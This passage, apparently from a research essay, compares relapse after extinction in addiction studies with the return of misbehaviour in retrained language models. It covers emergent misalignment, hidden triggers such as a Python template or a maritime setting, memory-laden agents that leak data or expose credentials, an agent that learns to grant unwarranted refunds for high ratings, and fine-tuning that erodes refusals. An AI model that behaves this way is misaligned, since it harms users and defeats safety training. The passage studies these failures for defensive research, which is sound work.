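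Incubation of craving also does not seem to require lasting misery. *Negative Affective States Are Not Detected in Rats* reports no sign of low mood in rats after a drug regimen that makes oxycodone craving incubate. Incubation does accompany lasting brain changes, which *Persistent Neuroadaptations in the Nucleus Accumbens Core Accompany Incubation of Methamphetamine Craving* found in part of the reward system in rats.

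### A model on the shelf

A model with fixed weights and no stored notes has no counterpart to these changes, so a month on a disk doesn't change how likely it is to revert. If such a model starts misbehaving a month after release, the cause must be in what people are sending it or in the software around it.

Bouton's explanation of spontaneous recovery is the easiest to apply to a model because it only requires the learner to be able to tell that time has passed. A model can do this if its context includes the date. A retrained model could in principle behave well on prompts dated around the time of its retraining and worse on later ones. This would be renewal, with the date as the setting, and a developer could quickly check for it by changing the date in the prompt.

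Instances of a model do not learn from one another, so a harmful answer from one does not make the others more likely to give one, whereas a patient's lapse can affect what that patient does next. But the prompt that caused the harmful answer will work about equally well on every other instance, since they all use the same weights. Patients vary more, and a street corner that sends one back to heroin may have no effect on another.

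The difference helps developers most when they test a model. A rat that presses a lever without getting heroin is undergoing extinction, so the test itself may reduce its later drug seeking. *Insular cortex subregions have distinct roles in cued heroin seeking* limited its first test to 30 minutes for this reason. The methamphetamine researchers tested each rat only once, after 1, 7, 30 or 100 days, so they had to compare different rats. Each student who played the Andalusia game could likewise be in only one of the four groups. A developer can put the same model through all four conditions in any order, thousands of times, and the last test will start from the same state as the first.

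That many repetitions may be necessary because models usually choose their words partly at random, so a rare behaviour can easily fail to appear. If every answer had the 0.41% chance of being harmful measured with the Python template, a tester who collected 100 answers would have about a one-in-three chance of seeing at least one harmful answer, and would need about 730 answers for a 95% chance.

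Answering a question does not change a model, so the model gets no benefit from practice. A patient who gets through a difficult evening without using may learn something that helps on the next one, but a model that has answered a question safely 10,000 times is as likely to fail on the next attempt as it was on the first.

### Agents that keep notes

Many language models now work as agents that carry out tasks using tools such as email or a file system, and some agents have a memory that lasts between sessions. After a task, the software saves the exchange, or a summary of it, in a file or database. When a new request arrives, it looks for saved entries that are recent or similar in meaning and adds them to the context. Other agents read and edit their own text files. The weights stay the same, but the agent's answers depend on its history, so two copies that have worked for different people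 may answer the same request differently. If several instances share one set of notes, a slip by one can affect the others.

A change in an agent's work can easily be mistaken for a change in the agent. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) had an agent process 1,867 emails from one mailbox at Enron as the energy company approached collapse. Violations such as revealing private information increased, but they also increased for an agent without memory, because the emails were becoming more sensitive.

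Their main experiment avoids this problem. They let an agent's memory build up over a series of office tasks and, after every 200 tasks, tested the agent on the same 40 requests. The memory was read-only during each test so that the test couldn't change it. They also gave each request to the same model without any memory. They attributed a failure to the memory only if the answer with memory was unsafe, the answer without it was safe, and they could trace the unsafe content to something the agent had retrieved.

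The researchers tested eight memory designs on tasks from a simulated medical practice, a simulated university registrar's office and Enron mailboxes. The failure rate usually rose as the memory grew. In the simulated offices, it reached about 30–50% for designs that search widely through the whole history, but often stayed at 10–20% for one that favors recent exchanges. The Enron rates were lower but showed the same trend. These figures overstate the everyday risk, because the researchers picked requests on which at least one design failed in a pilot run. Randomly chosen requests led to fewer failures, though the rate still rose as the memory grew.

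Al-Tawaha and colleagues also shuffled the history before building the memory from it. Shuffling it in blocks of 50 exchanges largely preserved the rise in the failure rate. When they shuffled individual exchanges, several designs still got worse as memory grew, although the failure rate dropped substantially in a design that organizes its notes as a tree. The memory's contents therefore mattered more than their order. Order is crucial in relapse research, because a rat that learns to press a lever for heroin and then goes through extinction ends up in a different state from one that has the same sessions in reverse.

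Many of the failures were leaks or outdated facts. In one of the paper's examples, a medical assistant includes one diabetic patient's records in a reply to another. In another example, an agent uses an old ZIP code from memory although the current email thread corrects it. These failures can do harm, but they are not reversion, because nobody had trained the agent to use wrong addresses and then trained it to stop.

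A further experiment, more relevant to reversion, used OpenClaw and SecLaw, two platforms on which agents work directly with a user's files and keep their notes as plain text. Each test gave the agent a note of its own describing a routine that could expose passwords or other credentials. The researchers kept that note the same and added up to 20,000 tokens (pieces of words) of harmless notes about everyday programming. As the harmless notes grew, agents exposed credentials more often in all seven combinations of model and platform, and no agent ever flagged the danger. With GPT-5.4, the rate leveled off at 10% on OpenClaw but reached 30% on SecLaw.

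The researchers suggest that the extra text dilutes the model's attention to safety instructions and makes handling credentials seem normal. An agent's caution may weaken as ordinary work accumulates, even if the agent is never rewarded for misbehaving. To a user this could look like spontaneous recovery, but the cause would be the number of notes, not the passage of time. Time itself could matter if a memory system deletes old notes. If the system deletes a note warning against a past mistake after 90 days, the agent could repeat that mistake even though nothing else has changed.

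*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the memory result that most resembles reversion. An agent based on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through three rounds of software problems and saved the strategies it learned. Before this, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With the saved strategies in its context, it refused 54.4%, and the share of requests that counted as successful attacks, such as those that produced working harmful code, rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Developers train models to refuse such requests, so complying is arguably a behaviour that training had suppressed. But the study compared the agent with and without the saved strategies, so it does not show whether their content weakened the refusals or whether any long text would have done so.

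Shao and colleagues also simulated 100 rounds of customer service. The agent behaved steadily for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and got a high rating for it. By round 60 its safety had collapsed, because it had learned to associate refunds with high ratings. A single rewarded slip changed its later behaviour, as it might a person's, but the agent was learning a new bad habit rather than returning to an old one.

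Rewards also matter in *MemEvoBench*, a benchmark by Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026). They planted misleading entries among correct ones in the memories of agents built on nine models, then gave the agents three rounds of related tasks. The average failure rates in the three rounds were 75.9%, 75.2% and 80.1%. When a simulated user praised risky shortcuts and criticized caution, the rates were 71.6%, 84.9% and 87.8%.

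This apparent deterioration may only reflect harder questions in the later rounds, since each round used different ones. On tasks involving tools, Qwen3-32B without memory failed 78.3%, 83.1% and 89.2% of the time in successive rounds, almost the same as with it. Comparing results within one round is safer, and in the third round the biased feedback raised failures from 80.1% to 87.8%. Memory clearly mattered for questions that asked for advice. In the first round of these, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 67% of the time with the planted entries and 27.3% without them.

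Researchers could test for reversion by combining the read-only method with a model whose history they know. They would give the same notes from months of ordinary office work to the retrained GPT-4o and to a second GPT-4o that had only the chat training. At intervals, they would freeze the notes and ask both models the same questions several thousand times. If harmful answers became more common only in the model with the insecure-code history, that would be reversion. If they rose equally in both, the notes would be causing a new problem.

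Two more tests would help identify the cause. One would use irrelevant text of the same length to check whether the amount of text alone is enough to cause reversion. The other would use notes containing Python strings to check whether an agent can supply its own cue, since an agent that writes code all day could easily save something like the Python template in its notes and retrieve it weeks later.

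If notes cause reversion, they will be easier to deal with than a patient's memories, because developers can read and edit them. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that checks the retrieved notes before the agent answers. It caught 97–98% of the failures caused by memory in the simulated offices, but it also raised many false alarms. Xie and colleagues gave agents tools to correct their notes and search the web, which reduced Gemini's first-round failures on the advice questions from 67% to 19%. Telling Shao's coding agent to treat its notes only as references was less effective, raising refusals from 54.4% to 66.9%.

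### Models that keep learning

A released model that kept updating its weights would be more like a patient. Some industrial software already works this way. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) reports that MVTec has added continual learning to its image-recognition software to help it adapt to changes in a factory. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, tested similar methods on five years of maintenance data from Bosch and found that they reduced cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with the alternatives. Neither system is a language model. The weights of large language models generally change only when the developer releases a new version, which the developer can test first.

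The main technical risk Feuerriegel addresses is forgetting, in which a model loses what it learned earlier as it learns something new. A retrained model could forget its retraining. Shao and colleagues found a similar loss in models that train themselves using Absolute Zero, a method in which a model makes up coding problems and learns by solving them. In safety tests after every 10 of 200 training steps, the share of safe responses drifted downward. The researchers note that such a decline occurs even when the self-made problems contain nothing explicitly harmful. In one model, extra safety training afterwards raised the share only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its starting level. A different agent, which learned to operate a computer by practicing on its own failures, stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing websites.

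Forgetting could produce something like spontaneous recovery. If new training wore away the retraining faster than it wore away the original bad training, the old behaviour would return without anyone rewarding it, much as fear would return if safe memories faded faster than bad ones. The cause would still be further training, not time. Shao's experiments measured refusals and general safety rather than following one bad behaviour that researchers had trained into a model and then out again.

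Continual updating could also spread a lapse. If all instances share weights that are updated from every conversation, a slip that is rated well in one instance could become more likely in all of them. If each customer's copy learned separately, the copies would drift apart, and a test of one would be weaker evidence about the rest. A developer could still freeze a copy and test it thousands of times, but the result would apply only to that day's weights. The developer could also keep the weights that passed and restore them if the behaviour returned.

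## Whether treatment or retraining removes the old behaviour or hides it

A rat that has stopped pressing a lever for heroin may have lost the habit, or it may still have the habit but have since learned to suppress it. Likewise, when a retrained model passes its tests, its old behaviour may be gone or only hidden. Someone can easily bring back a hidden behaviour, but the animal or model would have to learn a removed one as if it were new. Tests of current behaviour cannot distinguish the two cases, so researchers have studied what happens under conditions that could bring the old behaviour back.

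### Extinction as new learning

The Rescorla-Wagner model, a classic theory of conditioning, treats what an animal knows about a cue as a single number. The number rises when the cue comes with a shock or a reward and falls when the cue comes alone. If each trial without a shock removed a fifth of what was left, the number would drop from 1 to about 0.1 after ten trials and 0.01 after twenty. The animal would then be in almost the same state as one that had never been shocked.

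*The computational nature of memory modification* (Gershman, Monfils and colleagues, 2017) explains why most researchers reject this prediction. Extinguished responses return after a delay, a change of place or another exposure to the shock, which couldn't happen if extinction had reduced the strength of the learned association to zero.

The usual alternative to erasure is that extinction creates a second memory. *The Plasticity of Extinction* credits Pavlov with the idea and reports that decades of experiments support it, many of them on rodents working for food. The 2026 paper *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning* likewise describes a fear memory that competes with an extinction memory. In Bouton's version, a change of time or place can favour the older memory.

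Gershman and colleagues propose that animals sort their experiences by hidden cause, and that this determines whether they form a new memory or revise an old one. If the shocks stop abruptly, the rat may infer a new cause and form a new memory, which leaves the old one intact. If it infers that the old cause is still present, it revises the old memory.

Time affects this inference because causes tend to persist. In the theory, each earlier trial adds weight to its cause in proportion to one divided by the time since that trial, while a new cause always has the same weight. Suppose there was one earlier trial, time is measured in hours and a new cause has a weight of 0.1. After one hour, the old cause has a weight of 1 and a probability of 91%. After 24 hours, its weight is only 0.04 and its probability is 29%. The animal then adjusts these probabilities by how well each cause predicts what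 it sees, so a missing shock makes the old cause less likely.

### When extinction seems to erase

Myers, Ressler and Davis (2006) taught rats to fear a cue and varied how long they waited before starting extinction. The fear returned in the usual ways when they waited a day or more, but little or none returned when they started within an hour.

A commentary in the same journal, *Is extinction of fear erasure or inhibition?*, concludes that early extinction "looks very much like erasure of the original association". It suggests that learning strengthens connections between brain cells and that extinction can undo this only for a short time afterwards. It also cites experiments from another laboratory in which drugs that block a type of calcium channel prevented extinction when it began an hour or more after the fear training, but had no effect when it began immediately. Early and late extinction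 therefore seem to work through different mechanisms.

A similar pattern appears in a sea slug. In *Behavioral and neural bases of extinction learning in Hermissenda*, Cavallo, Hamilton and Farley (2014) paired light with rotation, which made the slugs less inclined to move toward light. One extinction session 15 minutes later restored their original behaviour. A single session after 23 hours did not, but three daily sessions did.

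The amount of extinction may matter as well as its timing. In *Amount of fear extinction changes its underlying mechanisms*, An, Kim and colleagues (2017) found that a single extinction session mainly inhibited fear in rats, while repeated sessions increasingly erased it.

A reminder may also make an old memory changeable again. Gershman and colleagues describe studies in rats and people in which a single exposure to the cue, 10 minutes to an hour before extinction, reduced the later return of fear. In their theory, the reminder leads the animal to attribute the extinction trials to the original cause, so it revises the original memory.

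Most of this evidence comes from studies of fear, and the conditions for treating addiction are much less favorable. Patients usually start treatment months or years after they learned to use the drug, and they have used it many times since. Gershman and colleagues note that stronger and older memories are harder to modify after a reminder. Rodríguez-Lausell and colleagues describe nicotine experiments in which extinction weakened later renewal only if it came shortly after a reminder. This hints that the method could work for drugs, but weaker renewal doesn't show that the old behaviour was removed.

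### Fast relearning in rats

Relearning is a more direct test. If extinction had removed a habit, a rat should take about as long to relearn it as it took to learn it.

Rodríguez-Lausell and colleagues trained rats to work for alcohol, put some of them through extinction, and then let all of them earn alcohol again. The rats that had gone through extinction responded about as much overall as those that had not. They were slower only early in the session, and more extinction did not reliably lengthen the delay. The rats started faster in the place where they had originally earned alcohol, but they relearned in either place.

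Extinction did have one lasting effect. When the researchers kept raising the number of presses needed for a drink, the rats that had undergone extinction gave up sooner than the others. In a follow-up study, a cue that reminded rats of extinction reduced renewal but did not slow relearning once alcohol was available. A treatment that helps people cope with old surroundings may therefore offer little protection after they start using again.

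This is good evidence that alcohol seeking in rats is hidden rather than removed, although few experiments with other drugs have varied the setting in the same way. Researchers cannot ethically give people heroin to see how quickly a habit returns. Nearly all the Irish patients who lapsed in their first week went back to daily use. This is what we would expect if they relearned the habit quickly, but their recent withdrawal could also explain it.

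### Elasticity and rebound in models

A neural network has no separate place to store a second memory. Retraining adjusts the same weights that produced the bad behaviour, so it could in principle overwrite that behaviour. Jiaming Ji and colleagues offered the first prominent explanation of why it often doesn't. Their elasticity hypothesis compares an aligned model to a stretched spring that tends to return to its original shape.

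*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the hypothesis as a formula. Under this formula, each dataset a model has learned from pulls on it in proportion to the dataset's size multiplied by a measure of how far the model's output has shifted relative to that data. A model's first training, called pretraining, uses far more text than any later retraining. If it used a million times more, the same shift would produce a million times more pull toward the pretraining data. Further training of almost any kind should then move the model back toward its pretrained behaviour.

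Bach and colleagues found some support for this when they fine-tuned two models on 3,000 harmless examples, comparing examples that required large changes to the weights with examples that required moderate ones. In Qwen2.5-7B, harmful requests succeeded 2.1% of the time before this fine-tuning, 18.4% after the large-change examples and 5.8% after the moderate-change ones. The large-change examples also moved the model's output closer to that of the pretrained version, but their link to the exact direction back to the pretrained weights was modest.

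The elasticity hypothesis predicts that retrained models drift back toward what they learned in pretraining, not toward every earlier behaviour. Models learn from pretraining how to answer harmful requests, so the hypothesis can explain why their training to refuse them wears off. But Dubiński and colleagues retrained a GPT-4o model whose harmful answers came from fine-tuning on insecure code, after pretraining. A pull toward pretraining should weaken that behaviour, so something else must explain why some of it remained.

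*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) presents a newer theory that covers both cases. It derives how one small training step changes the probability that a model gives an aligned answer, and divides that change into two parts. The driving force comes from the new training examples and depends on whether they look more like the model's good answers or its bad ones. The rebound force comes from the model's current output and tends to oppose whichever kind of answer dominates.

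The simplest version has the model choose a single word, and assumes that training on one word affects the scores of others only through the need for all probabilities to add up to one. (Huang and colleagues call this the identity kernel.) The rebound force is then:

rebound = −(share of good output × narrowness of good output) + (share of bad output × narrowness of bad output)

Narrowness is the sum of the squared probabilities within a group. For example, a model might produce good output 90% of the time, choosing one good option in 90% of those cases and another in the remaining 10%. The narrowness of the good output is then 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. If the bad output is spread equally over ten options, its narrowness is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. The rebound is −(0.9 × 0.82) + (0.1 × 0.1) = −0.728, where the minus sign means a push toward bad output.

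If the good output is also spread equally over ten options, its narrowness drops to 0.1 and the rebound shrinks to −0.09 + 0.01 = −0.08. The model behaves just as well, but the push against its good behaviour is about nine times weaker. Refusals trained as one fixed sentence should therefore wear off faster than varied ones.

The driving force can outweigh the rebound or add to it. If training continues on the same narrow set of good answers, the driving force is +0.82 and its sum with the rebound is +0.092, so the good output still grows slowly. If the new examples are the ten bad options, the driving force is −0.1 and the sum is −0.828, compared with −0.18 for the model with varied answers.

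The same arithmetic works in reverse. If 90% of a model's output is bad and concentrated in the same narrow way, while its good output is varied, the rebound is +0.728. This could help explain why OpenAI needed only 120 examples of secure code to reduce a model's misalignment to 0%.

The rebound "force" acts only during training, unlike a craving. Huang and colleagues calculate the actual change by multiplying the two forces by the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and by the shares of good and bad output (0.9 × 0.1 here). Without a training step, nothing changes, however large the rebound, whereas heroin seeking in rats can grow over weeks of abstinence.

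Huang and colleagues could not measure the forces directly in real language models, so they tested whether models behaved as the theory predicts. They trained models to answer safely using four sets of examples, ranging from a single fixed refusal to answers in ten styles. The models with narrower training lost their safety faster, both when later training reversed it and when later training was ordinary instruction-following. The theory covers only fine-tuning on a limited number of example answers, and it is unclear whether it holds at the scale of commercial training.

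### Relearning tests in models

Huang and colleagues also ran the closest equivalent to the alcohol experiment. They trained a model toward one behaviour, reversed that behaviour with opposite examples, then trained the model on the first examples again. They varied the length of the first stage and began the last stage only when the model's score had returned to about where it started. When the behaviour was safety, the score was within half a percentage point of its starting value.

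The longer the first stage had been, the faster the behaviour came back. This held for safe answers, for positive and negative film reviews, and for emergent misalignment, which a few steps of harmful training fully restored. The misalignment result is less precise because the test used only 44 prompts and the scores had to match only within three points.

The researchers then looked for a trace in models whose behaviour was back to normal. They measured the probability Gemma-2-2B assigned to the answers used in the first stage of training. In one run on safety, the average per word or piece of a word was about 25% without that stage, but 35% after a long first stage that later training had reversed. For misalignment, it rose from about 10% to 12%, with more noise. A pull toward pretraining cannot explain why the size of the trace depends on the length of the first stage.

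Later training can also hide the behaviour that retraining added. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct extra training to refuse harmful requests, until none of the requests in their test succeeded. They then fine-tuned it on 100 harmless examples of ordinary instructions. After that, harmful requests succeeded 85.7% of the time against a version given 256 examples of refusal training and 59.6% of the time against one given about 10,000.

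Ten safety examples brought the rate back to 0%. After fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. Guo and colleagues also started the model's answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry", without changing any weights. This reduced the success rate from 85.7% to 34.85% in the first version and from 59.6% to 2.12% in the second. A fixed apology does not teach the model which requests are harmful, so the model must still have been able to recognize them.

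Measurements inside the model support this. After the harmless fine-tuning, a signal for refusal still grew through the model's layers, but a signal for compliance grew earlier and ended up stronger. Copying the last layer's activity from the safe version into the damaged one restored 96.9% of the difference between the two signals. This looks very much like the competition between memories that most extinction researchers describe, except that here the good behaviour lost.

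Limiting how the weights can change helps, but it helps less as the number of harmless training examples grows. Guo and colleagues repeated the harmless fine-tuning with LoRA, a method that restricts training to a small set of added weights. In the version with 256 refusal examples, harmful requests succeeded 24.5% of the time after 100 harmless examples and 58.8% after 5,000.

Fast changes of this kind can have a simpler explanation, such as a difference in answer length. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in turn on risky financial advice, safe financial advice and risky advice again. At first, only 40 safe examples sharply reduced the misaligned answers, and the second round of risky advice did not bring them back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After the researchers rewrote the safe answers to a similar length,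 most of the rapid realignment disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again.

Realignment therefore seemed quick and lasting in the first run largely because of answer length. Bach and colleagues similarly found that the examples that damaged safety most were often tasks with very short answers, which clashed with the model's usual long ones. Rao and colleagues' result doesn't overturn the other relearning studies, which used different data, but it makes any count of examples less reliable when the answers differ in length. It also doesn't show whether the misalignment was hidden or removed, because that requires a comparison with a model that never had the risky training.

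### What developers can do to a network

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) started from such a comparison in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained one small language model on English and Korean text, and a second, which they call the oracle, on English alone. Their goal was to make the first model lose its Korean.

Researchers trained a bilingual model to imitate an oracle, a model that had never seen Korean, on both languages until their outputs almost matched. They trained a new network with random weights the same way. Both imitators then behaved like the oracle, but when the researchers trained them on Korean text, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster, while the new network took about as long as the oracle. The result was the same when the researchers tried to remove multiplication and division instead of Korean.

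This result is strong evidence that good behaviour does not prove the old behaviour has been removed. The two imitators had learned to produce nearly the same output, and the main difference between them was whether their weights had once encoded Korean. The result also suggests a remedy that medicine lacks, because nobody can move a patient's good habits into a new brain and leave the rest behind.

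Distillation, which trains a new network to imitate an existing model, can make unlearning harder to reverse even when the existing model has seen the unwanted data. Lee and colleagues used three existing unlearning methods to suppress an ability in a trained model, then distilled the result into a new network. In every comparison, the new network relearned the ability more slowly than the model it had copied, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen the unwanted data. Distillation helped least when the unlearning had also damaged abilities the researchers wanted to keep.

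Training a network from random weights takes a lot of computing power, so they also tried a partial version called UNDO. It shrinks the unlearned model's weights, adds random noise, and trains the damaged model to imitate the undamaged one. More damage makes relearning slower but requires more computing power. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, while using 60–80% of the computing power.

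Restoring an earlier version is simpler if the developer has saved the weights from before the bad training. The restored weights are identical to the old ones, so no trace of the bad training can remain. There seems to be no published relearning test of this remedy, but the restored model would have to perform exactly as the original did, and learn the bad behaviour from the same examples just as easily. Restoring loses everything useful the model has learned since, and it does not help if the behaviour came from pretraining.

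Developers can filter unwanted material out of the data before pretraining, and can also suppress the model's learning of it during pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tested both methods using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed the documents with the most medical content, up to 20% of the text, and trained models on the rest. For the DETER versions, they followed every 50 ordinary training steps with one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents.

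They then fine-tuned each model on medical articles from PubMed and counted how many tokens it needed before it could predict such articles as well as a model trained on all the data. They also tested RMU, one of the unlearning methods that Lee and colleagues used, and a finer filter that hides individual medical words.

| Method | Tokens needed, 113-million-parameter model | Tokens needed, 1.03-billion-parameter model |
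|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 130,000 | 100,000 |
| Filtering individual words | 160,000 | 230,000 |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning with RMU | 170,000 | 150,000 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during pretraining (DETER) | 390,000 | 2,090,000 |

In the larger model, suppression during pretraining made relearning about 20 times slower than filtering documents alone did, while unlearning after pretraining made it only about 1.5 times slower. The larger DETER model was also somewhat worse at biology, which was closer to the suppressed material than any other subject Glarou and Jaggi wanted to keep.

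Even 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's pretraining text. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the fine-tuning to 0.08%, the DETER model still did worse on medical questions than the model with filtered documents, but no longer worse than the one with filtered words. The low counts may also overstate how quickly the models acquired medical knowledge, because a model can get better at predicting PubMed articles partly by learning how they are written.

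A larger uncertainty is whether any of these figures apply to a retrained model's bad behaviour. Korean, multiplication and medicine are bodies of knowledge, so a model without them has a lot to learn. A model needs little new knowledge to give harmful advice, since it can already recognise bad advice and only has to start giving it. Filtering or distillation might therefore delay the return of misalignment much less than the return of Korean. To test this, someone could distil a retrained insecure-code model into a new network and compare how quickly misalignment returns in each.

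### Telling hidden from removed

These experiments suggest a procedure for any retrained model. It requires a control model with the same starting weights and the same retraining, but without the bad training.

1. Measure the behaviour in both models and confirm that their scores match. If the retrained model already does worse, even if only with a particular cue, some of the behaviour is still there and the remaining steps are unnecessary.
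2. Prepare new examples of the bad behaviour, and make sure that differences in length or format cannot explain the result.
3. Train copies of both models on these examples, test them every few steps, and record how many examples each needs to reach a chosen rate of bad answers.
4. Repeat this with several learning rates and several random orderings of the data, and compare the fastest relearning of each model.
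5. Train fresh copies of both on ordinary, harmless examples, to see whether the behaviour returns in the retrained model without any bad examples.

If the control needs 1,000 examples and the retrained model needs 50, the behaviour was hidden. If both need about 1,000, it was removed, as far as this test can detect. Guo and colleagues' ten safety examples are strong evidence of hidden refusals only if a model without refusal training would need many more.

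Researchers can also look for traces inside the model without any retraining. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, studied models that had memorized particular texts, such as the opening of a software license. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from a model's internal activity whether the model was reading a memorized passage or a similar unmemorized one. They then tested the probe on a passage left out of its training. In a small test model, five published unlearning methods changed what the model wrote but left the probe 100% accurate.

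Probe results are easy to misread. Some methods reversed the signal instead of removing it, so the probe got almost every answer wrong. An auditor might take 10% accuracy as proof of removal, but swapping the two labels would give 90%. High scores can also occur by chance. In one of Rupa and Andy's analyses, the best result across several layers reached 92.9% or more in one of every 20 trials with randomly shuffled labels.

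A trace may also have little effect on behaviour. When Rupa and Andy deleted the direction that the probe was reading in one layer, the model still recited the text almost as well as before. Similarly, Rao and colleagues tracked changes in the weights during training and found that sudden shifts did not reliably coincide with changes in misalignment. A probe can show that something remains, but researchers need a relearning test to measure how easily the behaviour comes back.

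The relearning test can show that a behaviour is hidden, but it can't prove that the behaviour was removed, because different examples or a different training method might bring it back faster. The test is also insensitive when models learn the behaviour easily. If the control needs only 60 bad examples to learn it and the retrained model needs 50, the difference could be chance, and both models are at risk from further training anyway.

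Finally, the procedure mostly concerns reversion through further training. The Python template drew harmful answers from the retrained GPT-4o without any further training, and a developer who did not try the template in the first step would have missed them.

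## How old settings bring the behaviour back

Renewal is the form of relapse that most resembles the retrained GPT-4o's response to the Python template. In renewal, an extinguished response returns outside the setting where it was extinguished. Researchers have measured both effects, which differ in size and in what can trigger them.

### Renewal in animals and people

In the standard experiment, called ABA renewal, an animal learns a response in one place (A), undergoes extinction in a second (B) and is then tested back in A. *Renewal of Drug Seeking by Contextual Cues After Prolonged Extinction in Rats* (Crombag and Shaham, 2002) reports such an experiment with rats that pressed a lever for a mixture of heroin and cocaine. One place had striped doors, white light, a running fan and a smell of Vicks VapoRub. The other had clear doors, red light, no fan and a smell of acetic acid.

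After ten days of training, the rats pressed about 32 times and received about 18 doses in two hours. The researchers then removed the drug for 20 daily sessions, though presses still switched on the light and pump that had accompanied each dose. Pressing declined at about the same rate in both places.

On the last day, 13 rats that had gone through extinction in B went back to A. They got no drug there either, but they pressed about as much as they had before extinction. Twelve rats that stayed in their extinction setting pressed less, as did eight that had both learned to press and stopped pressing in A before moving to B. A change of surroundings alone did not restart the behaviour in this experiment.

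*Context-induced relapse after extinction versus punishment* (Marchant, Campbell and colleagues, 2018) reports that other researchers have since found ABA renewal with heroin alone, cocaine, alcohol, nicotine and methamphetamine. In *Effect of chronic delivery of the NOP/MOR partial agonist AT-201*, male and female rats sought heroin more in the old setting, and neither of two experimental drugs that act on opioid-related receptors changed this. Renewal also occurs in human smokers and drinkers, according to *Effects of Vivo Morpholino Knockdown of Lateral Hypothalamus Orexin/Hypocretin on Renewal*.

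Renewal doesn't depend on a drug. Rodríguez-Lausell and colleagues describe strong renewal in rats that worked for sucrose, although sucrose seeking faded over repeated tests while alcohol seeking held steady. Siegel's work on tolerance showed that an old place can also make a drug user's body prepare for a dose, but the sucrose results suggest that renewal can happen without this preparation. Renewal is therefore a better candidate for comparison with a model than relapse driven by withdrawal.

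Returning to the original setting seems to matter more than just leaving the place where extinction happened. In *Comparing ABA, AAB, and ABC Renewal of Appetitive Pavlovian Conditioned Responding*, Khoo, Sciascia and colleagues (2020) taught rats that a sound signalled alcohol or sucrose, then counted how often the rats checked the delivery port. They used 23 rats for each of three designs.

When rats returned to the original place after extinction elsewhere, 19 of the 23 responded more than they did in the extinction setting. When the test was in a third setting (ABC renewal), 15 responded more than at the end of extinction, but the average increase was three to four times smaller and not statistically significant. When learning and extinction happened in the same place and the test was elsewhere (AAB renewal), six responded more.

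The sucrose rats in the ABC experiment took the test in both the original setting and the third one. They averaged 2.9 extra checks during the sound at the end of extinction, 7.5 in the third setting and 12 in the original one. Khoo and colleagues list earlier studies that show a similar pattern. None of the three that looked for AAB renewal with heroin, cocaine or a mixture of the two found it, while the studies with food had mixed results.

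Patients usually stop taking a drug while it is still available, because of the harm it is doing to their health, family or job. To imitate this, Marchant and colleagues let rats keep earning alcohol in the second setting but followed some of the lever presses with an electric shock. The rats cut back, then sought alcohol again when they returned to the first setting. Shocks that came at random, whatever the rat did, had no effect on drinking. Cocaine seeking also returns after punishment, and *Role of anterior insula cortex in context-induced relapse of nicotine-seeking* reports the same for nicotine.

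The behaviour looked the same after extinction and after punishment, but the brain mechanisms differed. In the studies that Marchant and colleagues review, silencing the basolateral amygdala reduced cocaine seeking in the old setting after extinction but increased it after punishment.

### Why a place has this effect

Crombag and Shaham considered three explanations. The first is that the old place itself becomes a signal for the drug, and extinction elsewhere leaves that signal intact. But if pressing depended on this signal, rats should have pressed less as soon as they moved to the second place for extinction, and they did not.

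A second possibility is that the place of extinction comes to inhibit the response, so the response returns when the animal leaves. Crombag and Shaham doubted this, partly because Bouton's group had repeatedly failed to find such inhibition in other experiments. But Marchant and colleagues report that Todd, Bouton and others later found a direct inhibitory link between the extinction setting and the response in animals that had not worked for drugs. Nobody had yet run comparable studies with drugs.

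The third explanation is that the place settles an ambiguity. After extinction, the light and the sound of the pump have two meanings, because they were first followed by a dose and later by nothing. The rat uses its surroundings to work out which meaning applies, much as a reader uses the rest of a sentence to work out whether "bank" refers to money or a river. This would explain why moving the rats did not affect their pressing at the start of extinction, when the light and pump had only ever meant a dose.

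A model could have a counterpart to this mechanism, which requires only that the learner has had conflicting training and can tell from its input which training applies. It doesn't depend on having a body or on the passage of time. Dubiński and colleagues propose something similar for language models. Fine-tuning on bad examples can change how a model behaves everywhere, or it can tie the change to features of those examples, such as code formatting. Later training on good examples may remove most of the general change but leave some of the change tied to those features.

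### Fish recipes and Python strings

To test this, Dubiński and colleagues ran several experiments besides the one with the retrained GPT-4o. In one, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes they had generated, of which 20% were for fish dishes containing poison and 80% were for safe dishes without fish. The poison in one baked cod recipe was crushed oleander leaves.

The model gave no misaligned answers to the eight ordinary questions. The researchers then gave the same questions a maritime setting. The model's answers were misaligned 8.7% of the time when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip, 4.3% when the user wanted to make quick money in the maritime industry, and 1.4% when the user asked for historical guests for a seafood dinner party. The model also did as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, so that test didn't reveal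 the misalignment either.

Misalignment was less confined to sea-themed questions in GPT-4.1. Even with only 10% poisonous recipes, the model also gave misaligned answers to several ordinary questions.

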